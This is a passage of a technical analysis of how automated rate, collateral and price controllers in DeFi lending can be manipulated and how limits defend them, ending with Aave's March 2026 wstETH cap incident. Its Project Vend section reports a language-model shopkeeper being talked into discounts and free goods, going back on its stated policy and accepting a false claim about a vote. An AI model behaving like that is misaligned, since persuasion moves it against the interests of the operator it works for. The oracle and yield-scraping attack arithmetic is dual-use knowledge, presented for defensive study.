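The forgetting factor, ρ, determines how much weight the newest observation gets. In the long run, its share of the total weight is 1 − ρ, which is 15% at ρ = 0.85 and 1% at ρ = 0.99. With a low ρ, the estimate follows real changes faster, but a manipulated trade also has more influence on it. In the team's simulations, when the market changed slowly, the typical error in estimated demand was 51.5 at ρ = 0.99 and 54.1 at ρ = 0.85. When the market changed quickly, the error was 107.6 at ρ = 0.99 and 58.1 at ρ = 0.85. A version that adjusts ρ automatically did better than every fixed value tested in both cases.

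The team compared the controller with the fixed curve of Compound, a lending protocol similar to Aave, on three pools of dollar-pegged tokens. Both aimed for 80% utilisation:

| Pool | AgileRate, mean squared error | Compound's curve, mean squared error | Typical miss in points of utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAI | 0.0085 | 0.0141 | 9 against 12 |
| USDC | 0.0009 | 0.0079 | 3 against 9 |
| USDT | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 1 against 6 |

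The learned controller clearly won, but the test favoured it. The participants were simulated borrowers and lenders whose behaviour followed straight lines that the team had fitted to Compound's records from February 2024 to February 2025, so the controller's model was guaranteed to have the right shape. The lines predicted real loans and deposits three hours ahead with average errors of 1% to 2.1%. But totals that move slowly are easy to predict over three hours, so this accuracy is little evidence of how people would react to a different controller.

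### How far one participant can move the rate

To analyse manipulation, the team assumed a controller that, much like Phased, alternates between testing rates and charging the best one. They proved that participants too small to affect the rate have no reason to misreport. Their Theorem 4.2 bounds what one large borrower or lender can do.

Suppose loan demand at zero interest is b = 100, deposits are fixed at L = 80, and target utilization is U* = 0.8, which corresponds to 64 in loans. Each percentage point added to the interest rate reduces loan demand by 5, so a = 500 when the rate r is written as a decimal. If everyone is truthful, 100 − 500r = 64 and the rate is 7.2%.

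One borrower accounts for 10 of the 100, and pretends to be unwilling to pay more than 6.2% by repaying whenever the controller tests a higher rate. At 6.2% the total borrowed is 59 without this borrower and 69 with it. Both are 5 away from the target of 64, and no other rate gets closer, so the controller can end up charging 6.2%. Pretending to stop at 6.0% would fail, because the controller could charge slightly more and lend 60 to the others, which is closer to the target than the 70 it would lend with the strategic borrower included. The borrower can therefore lower the rate by at most one point. This raises the pool's utilisation from 80% to 86%, leaving less cash for withdrawals.

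In general, if the attacker's share of demand or supply is δ, the theorem limits the change in the rate to the larger of

- δb / (2a) for a borrower
- U*δL / (a(2 − δ)) for a lender

With δ = 0.1, the limit is 1 percentage point at a = 500 and 10 points at a = 50, and the borrower's term is the larger one in both cases. The limit grows without bound as a approaches zero. In this example, the truthful rate also rises tenfold, from 7.2% at a = 500 to 72% at a = 50, so the limit is the same fraction of the rate in both cases. If demand at zero interest were 67.6, the truthful rate at a = 50 would be only 7.2% and the limit would be 6.8 points, so the borrower could push the rate almost to zero.

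Testing discourages these lies only weakly. A borrower who pretends to have a lower maximum misses some good loans during the tests, and the proof uses that loss to limit how large a profitable lie can be. If every test uses a random rate from a 20-point range, the proof rules out profitable lies of more than one point only when testing takes up about 98% of the time.

Theorem 4.3 covers withholding on a fixed curve, and assumes that nobody else responds to the rate at all. If B is total borrowing and R is the rise in the rate between target and full utilisation, the limit for a lender is

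BδR / (L(1 − δ)(1 − U*))

and for a borrower it is the same without the factor 1 − δ. With B = 64 and R = 0.75, the lender's limit is about 33 points. It corresponds to a lender who withdraws its whole 8 million, which pushes utilisation from 80% to 88.9%. But that lender no longer earns anything in the pool. If the curve charges 7.2% at the target and outside investments pay as much as the pool did, the lender does best by withdrawing a little over half, which raises the rate by about 17 points.

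Comparing 33 points with 1 point would suggest that the fixed curve is far easier to manipulate, but the two limits rest on different assumptions. The first lets other borrowers respond, and the second does not. For a fairer comparison, the last column below puts the same responsive borrowers on the fixed curve, assuming that the curve would hit its target if everyone were truthful:

| Loans lost per extra point on the rate | Learned controller, limit for a borrower | Learned controller, limit for a lender | Fixed curve, lender withdraws everything |
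|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (a = 500) | 1.0 point | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 (a = 50) | 10 points | 6.7 points | 9.2 points |
| none (a = 0) | no limit | no limit | 33 points |

On these numbers, the two designs are about equally exposed when borrowers respond. When borrowers barely respond, the fixed curve still has a maximum rate, but the learned controller keeps moving the rate to try to produce a reaction.

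### Ignoring unusual trades

AgileRate also tests an estimator that gives less weight to data far from its predictions. Prediction errors up to 1.96 standard deviations of the usual noise get full weight, larger errors get less, and errors beyond 2.576 standard deviations get none.

They simulated two attacks on it. In the first, demand and supply swung randomly by 20% to 300% in about one step in ten. The rate set by plain least squares moved far from its optimum, while the rate set by the robust estimator hardly moved. In the second, a borrower exaggerated demand's sensitivity to the rate by a factor of up to 20, for 100 steps at a time. The worst normalised rate deviation was 3.13 with plain least squares and below 0.5 with the robust estimator.

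Even 0.5 is a large error if the figure is the gap divided by the optimal rate, since a rate that should be 6% could be 3% or 9%. The meaning of 3.13 is also unclear. The team interprets it as a rate 3.13 times its optimal value, yet describes the attack as a trick to lower the rate. Neither test measured whether the attacker made money.

An attacker can also evade the filter by changing its borrowing gradually enough to keep every error below 1.96 standard deviations, the range in which data keep their full weight. The team acknowledges that methods of this type remain vulnerable to subtle, deliberate bias. The filter can also screen out real changes. When a crisis begins, the first data look like outliers, so the controller may ignore the change until its estimate of normal noise adjusts.

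### Spiking a rule-based controller

Past trades also affect later rates under rule-based controllers that adjust the rate step by step. Chitra, Erins and Kulkarni (2023) described an attack on such controllers proposed by the lending protocols Euler Finance and Mars Protocol. The risk-management firm Gauntlet, which published the work, calls the attack "yield scraping". The attacker borrows heavily to raise utilisation and drive up the rate, then deposits enough to return utilisation to its target, where the controller stops adjusting. The rate stays at its new level while the attacker collects interest and gradually unwinds both positions.

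Suppose a pool has deposits of 100 million, loans of 50 million, a target utilisation of 50% and an interest rate of 4%. An attacker borrows the remaining 50 million, which raises utilisation to 100%. With a gain of 0.1, the controller adds five percentage points, so the rate becomes 9%. The attacker then deposits 100 million, which brings utilisation back to 50%.

This position makes no profit. The attacker pays 9% on 50 million, which is 4.5 million a year. Depositors earn 9% × 50% = 4.5%, so the attacker's 100 million also earns 4.5 million a year. The same is true for an attack of any size on a pool that starts at its target. If the attacker adds a deposit y and keeps utilisation at U*, its loan must be U*y. At a rate r it pays rU*y, and it earns the same amount minus the protocol's cut. The ratio of loan to deposit stays the same while the attacker unwinds, and the attacker pays extra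 interest during the spike. A newcomer therefore pays at least as much as it earns.

The published calculation shows a profit because it sums revenue over the pool's whole supply, including other people's deposits, and the cost of unwinding over all the pool's loans. It also assumes that depositors earn γ times the borrowing rate on every unit they deposit. Borrowers pay interest only on what they have borrowed, so at 50% utilisation γ cannot exceed 0.5 unless depositors receive more than borrowers pay. Chitra and colleagues instead interpret a γ of 0.5 as meaning that the protocol keeps half the interest. They discuss holding γ below the target utilisation as a costly defence, but any pool that keeps some of the interest already meets that condition.

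The attack does work for a large existing lender who can afford a short, expensive loan. If 20 million of the original 100 million belongs to the attacker, the spike raises the return on that money from 2% to 4.5%, an extra 500,000 a year. The attacker can skip the holding phase and repay the loan after one step, because the rate stays at 9% until other borrowers or lenders react.

No later version appears to correct the accounting. Gauntlet's page for the paper lists no revision after July 2023. Gauntlet's *Lending Market Improvements*, a comment on an Aave proposal for automated rates, repeats the same steps. *A Curationary Tale* (Chitra, 2025) uses a separate model to argue for adaptive loan pricing.

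A large holder can attack the token-buyback controller from the previous section in a related way, by selling some tokens to push the price down and trigger a purchase by the treasury, then selling the treasury the rest. In a standard PID controller, the rate-of-change term makes the first purchase larger, because the gap between the price and its target is growing. Cheng and colleagues expected this term to dampen the controller's reaction to such sudden drops, but their simulation results are consistent with a larger first purchase. The treasury lost much less with the version that limited its reaction to sudden price changes.

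### What the defences cost

Chitra and colleagues suggest several defences against the spike, each with a cost to ordinary users:

- **A wider spread between borrowing and deposit rates.** The attacker loses more on each matched loan and deposit, but honest lenders earn less too. If the responsive ones leave, the remaining market is easier to manipulate. Gauntlet's comment on the Aave proposal recommends lowering the "reserve factor", which appears to mean γ. On Aave, the reserve factor is the share the protocol keeps, and lowering that would make the attack cheaper.
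- **Deposits from the protocol's treasury when the rate jumps.** These bring utilisation down, but the treasury has to keep money available for them.
- **A cap on new deposits after a sudden jump.** This blocks the holding phase, but an existing lender profits without it. It also turns away honest deposits when the pool is short of cash, and disrupts services that move customers' money between pools automatically.
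- **Averaging utilisation over several steps.** The attacker then has to keep paying until the average catches up, which Chitra and colleagues find makes the attack much more expensive. The controller also responds more slowly to a real shortage.

Responsive participants are the most general defence, because they counteract the attacker by repaying loans when the rate is too high or borrowing when it is too low. AgileRate suggests making it easier to move money between competing pools and encouraging markets in fixed-rate loans and interest-rate futures, where traders can profit from correcting a distorted rate. It leaves open how to value these contracts, and a new pool cannot count on having such markets.

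The speed of the response matters as much as its size. In Compound's records, the delay that best explained borrowing in the DAI pool was 78 hours, and for deposits it was 48 hours. In the USDC and USDT pools it was only three hours. A day-long attack on the DAI pool might therefore meet almost no resistance, even if borrowers respond strongly over a week. Gauntlet, a vendor describing its own product, reports that one group of vaults it manages took up to 10 days to return to balance after deposits grew fortyfold. A delay of days is consistent with the DAI figures.

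Before launch, operators should therefore estimate how strongly participants other than the largest ones would respond over the few hours an attack might last, and use the weakest plausible response in the formulas above. A gain that is safe in a responsive market can still leave the controller open to manipulation when few people are watching the rate, such as late at night. The stability check in the previous section needs the steepest plausible slope instead.

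## How false inputs and wrong objectives mislead the controller

The manipulators in the previous section made real trades, so the controller's data were accurate. A controller can also go wrong because its data are false, or because it pursues the wrong goal with good data. Four faults need separate treatment, since a defence against one often does nothing for the others:

| Fault | What an attacker must control | What the operator would see |
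|---|---|---|
| False reading at decision time | A data feed, or the market behind it, for a moment | The parameter jumps along with one input, which disagrees with other sources and soon returns to normal |
| Corrupted training data | Some of the records or rewards that the model learns from, usually for a long time | Training looks normal, but the model settles on a poor setting |
| Wrong objective | Nothing, although participants can exploit it | The reward rises while results that the reward leaves out get worse |
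| Persuasive text | A way to send messages to a language model | A friendly conversation, then a price that costs and demand don't justify |

A single false number can cause two of these faults if the controller acts on it and later trains on the log that contains it. The section on auditing covers an energy-market experiment with false generation data.

### A false price in a lending market

Lending pools get the price of collateral from an oracle, a service that supplies outside data. If that price is too high, a borrower can borrow more than the collateral is worth and never repay. Chainlink, which sells price feeds, warns in *Understanding Economic Exploits in DeFi* about feeds that read one thinly traded exchange, where a single large trade moves the price. Attackers often pay for that trade with a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction.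 *Auto.gov* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts the losses from such attacks at $8 million for the protocol bZx in 2020 and $130 million for Cream Finance in 2021. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, puts the loss at Mango Markets in 2022 at $114 million.

Xu and colleagues trained a controller to limit these losses. It adjusts the collateral factor, the share of a deposit's value that its owner may borrow. At a factor of 0.8, a $100 deposit supports $80 of loans. The controller is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. At each step it can raise, lower or keep the factor for each of three tokens: ether, the dollar-pegged USDC, and TKN, an invented token with a volatile price. No change can exceed 2.5%. The reward is the growth in the protocol's reserves minus its bad debts, compared with a twin simulation in which all three factors stay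 at 0.8.

One scripted user represents the whole market and attacks at three random steps in each 600-step run. In each attack, the price of TKN rises 200-fold, and the user deposits TKN, borrows as much ether and USDC as possible, and defaults. Training took 7,301 runs, or about four hours on a laptop. Bankruptcies became much rarer after about 5,000 runs, while under the fixed setting they continued at a fairly even rate. The trained controller finished about 10% ahead of the fixed setting without attacks and over 60% ahead with them.

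Each of those two figures comes from a single run, chosen by a rule that favoured the controller. The team picked the first run that scored in the top quarter of those with a positive score, which means the controller had beaten the baseline. The baseline is also easy to beat under attack, because it accepts TKN at 0.8 while the competing lenders in the simulation give TKN no collateral value.

The team also tested the controller on real daily prices. It earned 14% more profit than the better of two adaptive alternatives and ten times as much as a fixed setting of 0.8, the only fixed setting in the comparison. This test contained no planted attacks, so it gives no evidence about manipulation. The controller changed its factors only in the first few steps, so a better fixed setting might have done just as well.

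### An attacker who knows the policy

At 200 times the true price, $100 of TKN counts as $20,000. The attacker can borrow $16,000 against it at a factor of 0.8, and $2,000 even at a factor of 0.1. Only a factor below 0.005 makes the attack unprofitable. Xu and colleagues report that the trained controller kept its factors moderately high because attacks were rare. Unless TKN was an exception, an attacker could still have emptied the other pools. The controller also could not have reacted in time, because it needs at least 32 steps to lower a factor from 0.8 to nearly zero and the attack takes one step.

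A real attacker would wait until the collateral factor was high and the pools were full of cash, rather than strike at random. Someone who knew the policy could first nudge its inputs, such as prices or utilisation, to make it raise the factor. The price spike could also be far smaller than the 200-fold spike used in every training attack. At a factor of 0.8, any price more than 25% too high lets the attacker borrow more than the collateral is worth, and a rise of that size in a volatile token can look ordinary.

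Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could work out the model by probing it, predict its next action, or feed it inputs that destabilise it. They suggest more rigorous training, monitoring and regular updates. Their tests give no evidence that the current policy would withstand such an attacker. It would also be simpler to keep the false price from reaching the controller.

### Checking a price before using it

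Suppose five sources report prices of 99, 100, 101, 20,000 and 20,000. Their average is 8,060, but their median is 101. An attacker must corrupt three of the five to push the median outside the range of the honest prices. The median gives this protection only if the sources are independent. If three of them copy their price from the same exchange, one trade there moves the median, so operators need to trace each source to the market its price comes from.

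A plausibility check rejects readings that look impossible, such as a price more than 20% away from the last accepted one. It stops a 200-fold spike. But like the robust least-squares estimator in the previous section, it misses gradual manipulation, such as a series of 15% steps, and can reject real changes. After a real 40% crash, the check would reject the new price, and the pool would keep lending at the old one unless a rejection also stopped new loans.

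Chainscore Labs recommends reading the price from a deep, independent pool or averaging it over time. To see what averaging does, suppose a rule-based controller lets people borrow 80% of the price of each TKN, which is worth $1. Once a minute it reads the price from an exchange pool containing $1 million and one million TKN. In the most common type of pool, trades leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. An attacker who buys TKN until the price reaches m dollars overpays by

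$1 million × (√m + 1/√m − 2)

compared with what the tokens are really worth. Pushing the price to $1.50 costs about $41,000. The attacker can then borrow $1.20 against each token, a gain of 20 cents, so the attack pays with more than about 206,000 tokens of collateral. If the controller read the price during the attacker's own transaction, the attacker could sell the tokens back immediately and even the $41,000 would nearly disappear.

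If the controller uses the average of the last 30 readings, the cheapest way to raise that average to $1.50 is to hold the price there for all 30 minutes. If other traders sell at the inflated price and bring it back to $1 after each reading, the attacker pays $41,000 thirty times, or about $1.24 million, and needs 6.2 million tokens of collateral to break even. Raising the average with a spike in a single reading would require a price of $16 and cost $2.25 million. But if nobody trades against the attacker, one push may keep the price up for the whole half hour, in which case averaging does little except make the attacker wait.

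The average also lags behind real price changes. If TKN really falls to 60 cents, the average drops by only 1.3 cents a minute. After ten minutes it is still about 87 cents, and the controller allows loans of 69 cents on a token worth 60. For the first 18 minutes, without manipulating the price, anyone can buy TKN, borrow more than they paid for it and leave the loan unpaid.

Operators can avoid much of this by lending against the lower of the latest price and the average. An attacker still has to raise the average to borrow more, while a crash lowers the lending price at the next reading. However, an attacker can then cheaply push the latest reading down for a short time, which could force the sale of honest borrowers' collateral, so using the lower price only for new loans is safer. For a controller that adjusts an interest rate step by step, a 30-reading average also adds about 15 steps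 of delay, which greatly reduces the gain the controller can safely use.

### Corrupting one participant's rewards

Input checks don't help when the readings accurately record the behaviour of people or programs acting on false information. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies markets and contests in which several programs learn by trial and error, each seeing only its own payoff. In the games it analyses, suitable learning methods lead all the programs to the same Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own action. The attacker alters only the payoffs that one program sees.

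Suppose the programs are firms choosing how much to produce. The attacker shifts the victim's payoff curve sideways, so that its best output appears to be δ lower than it is. The attacker then moves the curve up or down until the false payoff equals the true one at the false best output. The attacker has to falsify a lot while the victim tries different outputs, and less as the victim settles. Over T rounds, the total amount of falsification grows no faster than

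T^(1 − 2α/3)

where α measures how fast the learners converge. For the fastest known method α is 1/4, so the total grows as T^(5/6) and the average per round goes to zero. It does so slowly, though: over a million rounds, it falls by a factor of about ten.

For n firms in a market where the price falls as total output rises, Yao and colleagues guarantee a shift of order 1/n, which is a cautious bound. In their simulated market, the price is 10 minus 0.05 times total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Ten firms should produce 16.4 units each. Solving for the equilibrium with δ = 5 gives 7.3 units for the victim and 17.3 for each of the others, while total output falls by only 0.6%. In general, total output falls by 2δ/(n + 1), while the victim's output falls by nearly 2δ however many firms there are, as long as it would otherwise produce at least that much.

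A controller that reads only total output would therefore be almost unaffected in a large market. But a controller that sets each firm's quota or subsidy from that firm's own record would be badly misled, and its data would pass every check because the firm really did produce less. An attacker who can corrupt every firm's payoffs can also move this market's equilibrium in any direction.

Yao and colleagues simulated markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms, running each 20 times with δ = 10. The learners settled away from the true equilibrium at all three sizes, but the shifts were smaller in larger markets. By the team's figures, a δ of 10 is enough to stop the victim producing at any of these sizes, so the shifts were smaller partly because each firm in a larger market had less output to lose.

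The attacker must know the victim's payoff function and its action in each round. A rival firm's profits are hard to know that precisely, but a payment that follows a published subsidy formula is not. The controller can also be the victim if someone else can alter the feed that supplies its reward. Once the controller has settled on a setting, the false reward there matches the true one, so an audit of recent records would find nothing wrong. Testers would have to try other settings and measure the reward from a source they trust.

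Slower learning lets a controller tolerate more falsified input. Ignoring constants, the fastest version of one method reduces the squared distance from equilibrium about 1,000-fold over a million rounds and tolerates total falsification up to T^0.75, where T is the number of rounds. The slowest version tested reduces the squared distance only about fourfold but tolerates up to T^0.95. Choosing between them requires an estimate of how much an attacker could falsify, which operators rarely have.

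### Rewarding the wrong thing

A wrong objective does damage even without an attacker. In the toy pool from the first section, borrowers take out 120 − 6r million at a rate of r%, and utilisation reaches its 80% target at about 6.4%. Suppose the operators reward the controller for total interest instead. Interest peaks at $6 million a year when the rate is 10%, which is 15% more than at the target. But loans shrink by about a quarter and utilisation falls to 57%. An operator who watches only the reward would think the controller had improved.

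Auto.gov's reward has a similar gap, because it counts the protocol's profit and includes users' interests only where they affect that profit. Xu and colleagues also set the discount factor to 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one before it, and a loss ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth of a loss now. They nonetheless list attention to long-term consequences among their method's advantages. The reward also values reserves at current token prices, so a false price that lasted until the end of a step would register as profit. A manipulated price could therefore distort both the controller's decision and the reward used to judge it.

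### Talking a shop into discounts

If a language model sets prices and also talks to customers, a customer can change a price by asking. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes the first phase of an experiment in which one of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the checkout prices and dealt with customers, almost all of them employees, through the chat service Slack. It was a learned controller, but it had learned from text, and nobody had trained it to run a shop. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money even though this objective was reasonable.

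Customers talked the model into giving out numerous discount codes, and others used those codes to get their quoted prices reduced afterwards. It gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the shop's customers were staff. The model announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Some of its losses had little to do with persuasion, such as when it quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and when it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15.

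By the second report, in December 2025, the shop ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The model could now always see what each item had cost and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. It is hard to tell which change caused the improvement, because the models, instructions and tools changed together and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

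Anthropic also added a second agent to manage the shopkeeper and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both of these give up the full sale price. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it refused over a hundred. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that the two had many of the same blind spots. The company suggests the shop may have started making money despite the manager.

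Customers could still mislead both agents. The agents were ready to fix a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. In a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted one way. The shopkeeper accepted this and eventually announced that a staff member was the new chief executive. Anthropic invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to test the shop, and they also found ways to get free goods.

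Anthropic had added no dedicated defence against this kind of manipulation, and newer models may be harder to persuade. By April 2026 the company had reported a third experiment, involving a marketplace, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

### Keeping requests away from the price

A more reliable defence is to prevent the model that talks to customers from setting prices. The language model can record what the customer wants, and a separate program can calculate the price from cost and stock records without reading the conversation. Flattery or a sad story then cannot change the price, even if it influences the language model.

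This protection fails if the language model also fills in the facts that determine the price. A customer who falsely claims that an order never arrived can get the model to enter "refund due", and the pricing program will treat that as true. Such facts should come from payment and delivery records. The same restriction has to cover refunds, credits and free items, or customers can use them to get what they can no longer get as a discount.

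The shop loses some flexibility, since no formula covers every reasonable exception. A person can decide the unusual cases only if there are few of them, and Project Vend's manager handled more than 900 requests for leniency.

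## Choosing limits on the parameter

Input checks and better objectives make a bad setting less likely, and limits reduce the damage if an attack, a wrong objective or a bug still leads a controller to choose one. The same limits suit learned and rule-based controllers because they restrict only the setting, however it was chosen. But limits can also do harm, as in March 2026, when one meant to make an automated system on Aave safer contributed to about $26 million of wrongful forced sales.

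### What each limit stops

A range limit sets a fixed minimum and maximum for the parameter but allows any move at any speed between them. An unstable controller can still swing the parameter from one end to the other, as happened with the electricity price in the simulation by Tan and colleagues. A range also goes out of date when the right value changes. With a subsidy ceiling of 40 cents, the controller can overpay by up to 10 cents when the right subsidy is 30 cents, and by up to 20 if the right subsidy later falls to 20.

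A rate limit is a maximum change in a given time. It gives people a chance to notice a fault while the error is still small, but on its own it is weak over longer periods. A parameter that may rise by 3% every three days can rise by 34% in a month and about 36-fold in a year, because 1.03 multiplied by itself 122 times is about 36. The waiting time matters as much as the size of the step. In *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025), Chaos Labs proposed a limit of 5% every 14 days for one Aave setting, which compounds to about 3.6-fold in a year. According to the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*, which put the system into service, the final limit was 3% every three days. That looks stricter but allows ten times as much growth over a year. (A separate rule ties this particular setting to a live exchange rate, which keeps it from actually growing 36-fold.)

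A spending cap limits the money a controller can pay out. It covers losses that the other two limits miss, such as thousands of fake claims for a subsidy set at the right level. The cap has to apply to a period rather than to each payment. The token-buyback controller of Cheng and colleagues could spend only a set fraction of its treasury on each purchase, but at 5% per purchase, twenty purchases in a row would use 64% of the treasury.

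Sky (2025), a protocol that issues dollar-pegged tokens, describes caps that refill over time. One cap lets an automated fund deposit up to $100 million of tokens into a lending market, and this allowance refills at $50 million a day. Someone who took over the fund could therefore move $150 million in the first 24 hours and $50 million on each later day. Any spending cap is vulnerable to an attacker who uses up the allowance on purpose, leaving nothing for honest participants.

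Other limits apply to several parameters at once and rule out combinations that are wrong even though each value looks normal. For example, a borrowing rate of 6% and a deposit rate of 5.5% both look normal, but at 80% utilisation the interest from borrowers covers only 4.8% for depositors, so the pool runs at a loss. The learned policy in the Aave study by Qu and colleagues set the two rates separately and would have needed such a limit. These limits block only the combinations that someone thought to forbid.

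### Working back from the largest acceptable loss

Suppose a subsidy covers 10,000 units an hour and may rise by $0.02 per unit each hour. A fault makes the controller raise it as fast as the limit allows. The overpayment is $200 in the first hour, $400 in the second and so on, so after h hours the total is

10,000 × $0.02 × h(h + 1)/2

The table compares this with the loss when a range limit also stops the subsidy at $0.10 above the correct level:

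| People find the fault after | Rate limit only | Rate limit and range limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $4,200 | $4,000 |
| 24 hours | $60,000 | $22,000 |
| 60 hours (a weekend) | $366,000 | $58,000 |

The range limit hardly matters if people react within six hours. Over a weekend it prevents more than four-fifths of the loss.

Operators can also start with the largest loss they can bear and work out the limits from it. Suppose that loss is $10,000 and a fault might go unnoticed for 24 hours. A rate limit alone would have to be about a third of a cent per hour to keep the loss within $10,000. If operators keep the 2-cent rate limit, a range limit of 4 cents above the correct level holds the loss to $9,400. Cutting the rate limit to half a cent would let them widen the range only to 5 cents, for a loss of $9,750. When detection is slow, the range limit provides most of the protection.

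The detection time should be the slowest plausible one, including nights and holidays. The estimate of the number of claims should be just as cautious, because a higher subsidy attracts more than the usual 10,000 an hour. A spending cap removes the need to guess that number. If the correct subsidy is 30 cents, the programme normally costs $72,000 a day, and a cap of $80,000 limits the overspend to $8,000 however many people claim. In the 24-hour fault with both limits, the budget would run out after about 20 and a half hours. Participants would then get nothing until the next day, and some may have been counting on the money.

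A wrong setting causes losses faster for some parameters than for others. Interest builds up slowly, so a borrowing rate that is four percentage points too high for 16 hours costs the borrower about 0.007% of the loan, which the operator can refund. A wrong price for collateral can trigger forced sales within minutes. A limit on how fast such a parameter can change gives people almost no time to step in, so the largest single change it allows has to be harmless by itself.

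### What tight limits cost

Limits also hold the controller back when there is a real change in the right value. Suppose a shortage raises the right level of the same subsidy by $0.30 for a day. A subsidy one cent too high costs the operator $100 an hour. Assume that a subsidy one cent too low costs $300 an hour in customers the operator cannot serve, and that the controller raises the subsidy as fast as the limits allow.

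| Rate limit per hour | Range limit above the usual level | Cost of a 24-hour fault | Cost of a 24-hour shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $0.10 | $22,000 | $150,000 |
| $0.02 | $0.30 | $51,000 | $63,000 |
| $0.06 | $0.30 | $66,000 | $18,000 |

Going from the tightest limits to the loosest adds $44,000 to the cost of a day-long fault and saves $132,000 in a shortage. The loosest limits are cheaper on average if such shortages are more than a third as common as day-long faults. An operator that cannot survive a $66,000 loss can still use the loosest limits if it detects faults sooner. A fault that people find after six hours costs $12,000 with these limits.

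When each update is capped, a large change can take days. One of Aave's automated agents adjusts the extra interest that borrowers pay when a pool is fully lent out. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* cut the agent's limit for dollar-pegged tokens from 4 percentage points every eight hours to 2. Raising the setting by 30 points then takes 15 updates over nearly five days, by which time a run on the pool could be over. The old limit allowed the same increase in eight updates over a little more than two days.

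LlamaRisk, a second firm that advises Aave on risk, made a similar point in July 2025 when discussing Chaos Labs' proposal. One of the settings is meant to follow a token's yield but may change by only a tenth of its value every three days. If the yield rose from 10% to 30%, the setting would need 12 updates, over at least 33 days, to catch up. Meanwhile, Aave might undervalue the token as collateral. LlamaRisk still supported the proposal.

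A common compromise is to give the automated system narrow limits and let people make larger changes. In *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025), Chaos Labs limited automatic changes to Aave's deposit and borrowing caps to 30%, while people could change them by up to 100%. It left markets under $5 million entirely to people, because 30% may be too little when a small market grows quickly. This compromise works only if someone is available to make the changes that the automated system can't.

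Operators can also allow faster changes in the safe direction. A subsidy, for example, might fall quickly but rise slowly. The safe direction isn't always clear, though. Lowering the price that a pool assigns to collateral protects the pool from bad loans, but it can also make honest borrowers lose their collateral.

### Trading ahead of a capped change

When a rate limit holds a parameter far from its right value, everyone can predict the next few changes. Suppose a controller sells storage credits at $1.00, 10,000 a day, and may raise the price by 3% a day. A shortage lifts the right price to $1.20, which the controller can reach only on the seventh increase. If customers keep buying as usual, the seller gives up about $7,400 over the week. But customers know the price will keep rising, so they have reason to buy a week's credits on the first day. If they do, the seller gives up $14,000,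 and more if customers have room to store a month's supply and buy that instead.

A subsidy that rises slowly gives suppliers a reason to wait. If it has to rise from 30 cents to 60 at 2 cents an hour, a supplier who can postpone the work for 15 hours gets paid twice as much. Supply then falls just as the shortage begins, and the controller, which measures the drop in supply but not the reason for it, may set an even higher target for the subsidy.

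A tighter rate limit makes each step less profitable to anticipate, but it prolongs the period in which the direction of the change is obvious. A single large change, approved by people and announced only when it takes effect, gives outsiders no schedule to trade on. If the change has to be gradual, the operator can limit how much credit each customer buys per day, or charge the price that applies when the customer uses the credit.

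These examples are calculations, and documented cases are hard to find. The closest is a line in ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the SP-BEAM Module Smart Contracts* (2025), an audit of the program through which Sky changes its interest rates. ChainSecurity writes that, in the worst case, the people with permission to change rates could set any value within the limits and "potentially arbitrage". They would know about the next change before anyone else. ChainSecurity gives no example and does not estimate the profit.

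### Aave's cap on the wstETH price

The Aave incident involved a token called wstETH, which represents ether that its owners have locked up to help run the Ethereum network. The rewards accumulate inside the token, so each token slowly becomes worth more ether. Aave values wstETH by multiplying the price of ether by this exchange rate. Someone who could inflate the exchange rate, for instance with a stolen key or by donating ether to the contract behind the token, could carry out the false-price attack described in the previous section.

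BGD's *Correlated-asset price oracle*, the design by a firm that developed software for Aave, protects against this with a cap on the exchange rate:

cap = snapshot ratio × (1 + growth limit × years since the snapshot)

The snapshot ratio is a past exchange rate, and a timestamp records when the snapshot applies. Aave uses the live rate or the cap, whichever is lower. BGD suggested setting the growth limit somewhat above normal growth, such as 6% to 8% a year for a token that grows by 3% to 5%, and taking a new snapshot every month or two. It warned that a poorly maintained cap could undervalue a token. Commenters also asked for a lower bound to guard against falsely low prices, but BGD left that for a later version.

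Without new snapshots, the cap drifts upwards and protects less and less. Chaos Labs therefore proposed an automated agent to refresh the settings. The agent uses a statistical algorithm to calculate the growth limit from past yields, and reads the snapshot ratio from the token's contract.

### What happened on 10 March 2026

The agent's first update was for wstETH, whose stored snapshot was more than a year old. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) gives the numbers:

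1. The agent looked up the exchange rate of seven days earlier, 1.2282, as the new snapshot ratio.
2. Aave's contract held a ratio of 1.1572 and allowed an increase of at most 3% every three days, so the ratio rose only to 1.1919.
3. The timestamp had no matching limit, so it moved all the way to seven days earlier.
4. The contract added seven days of permitted growth to 1.1919, which gave a cap of 1.1939.
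5. The live rate was about 1.229. Because the cap was lower, Aave used the cap and valued wstETH about 2.85% too low.

The contract now treated 1.1919 as the exchange rate of a week ago, although wstETH had passed that level more than a year before. A ratio and timestamp from the same date are safe together, though the cap is looser when both are old. The rate limit restricted only the ratio, so it did not prevent the dangerous combination of a low ratio and a recent timestamp. If the agent had left the ratio at 1.1572 and moved only the timestamp, the price would have been about 5.7% too low.

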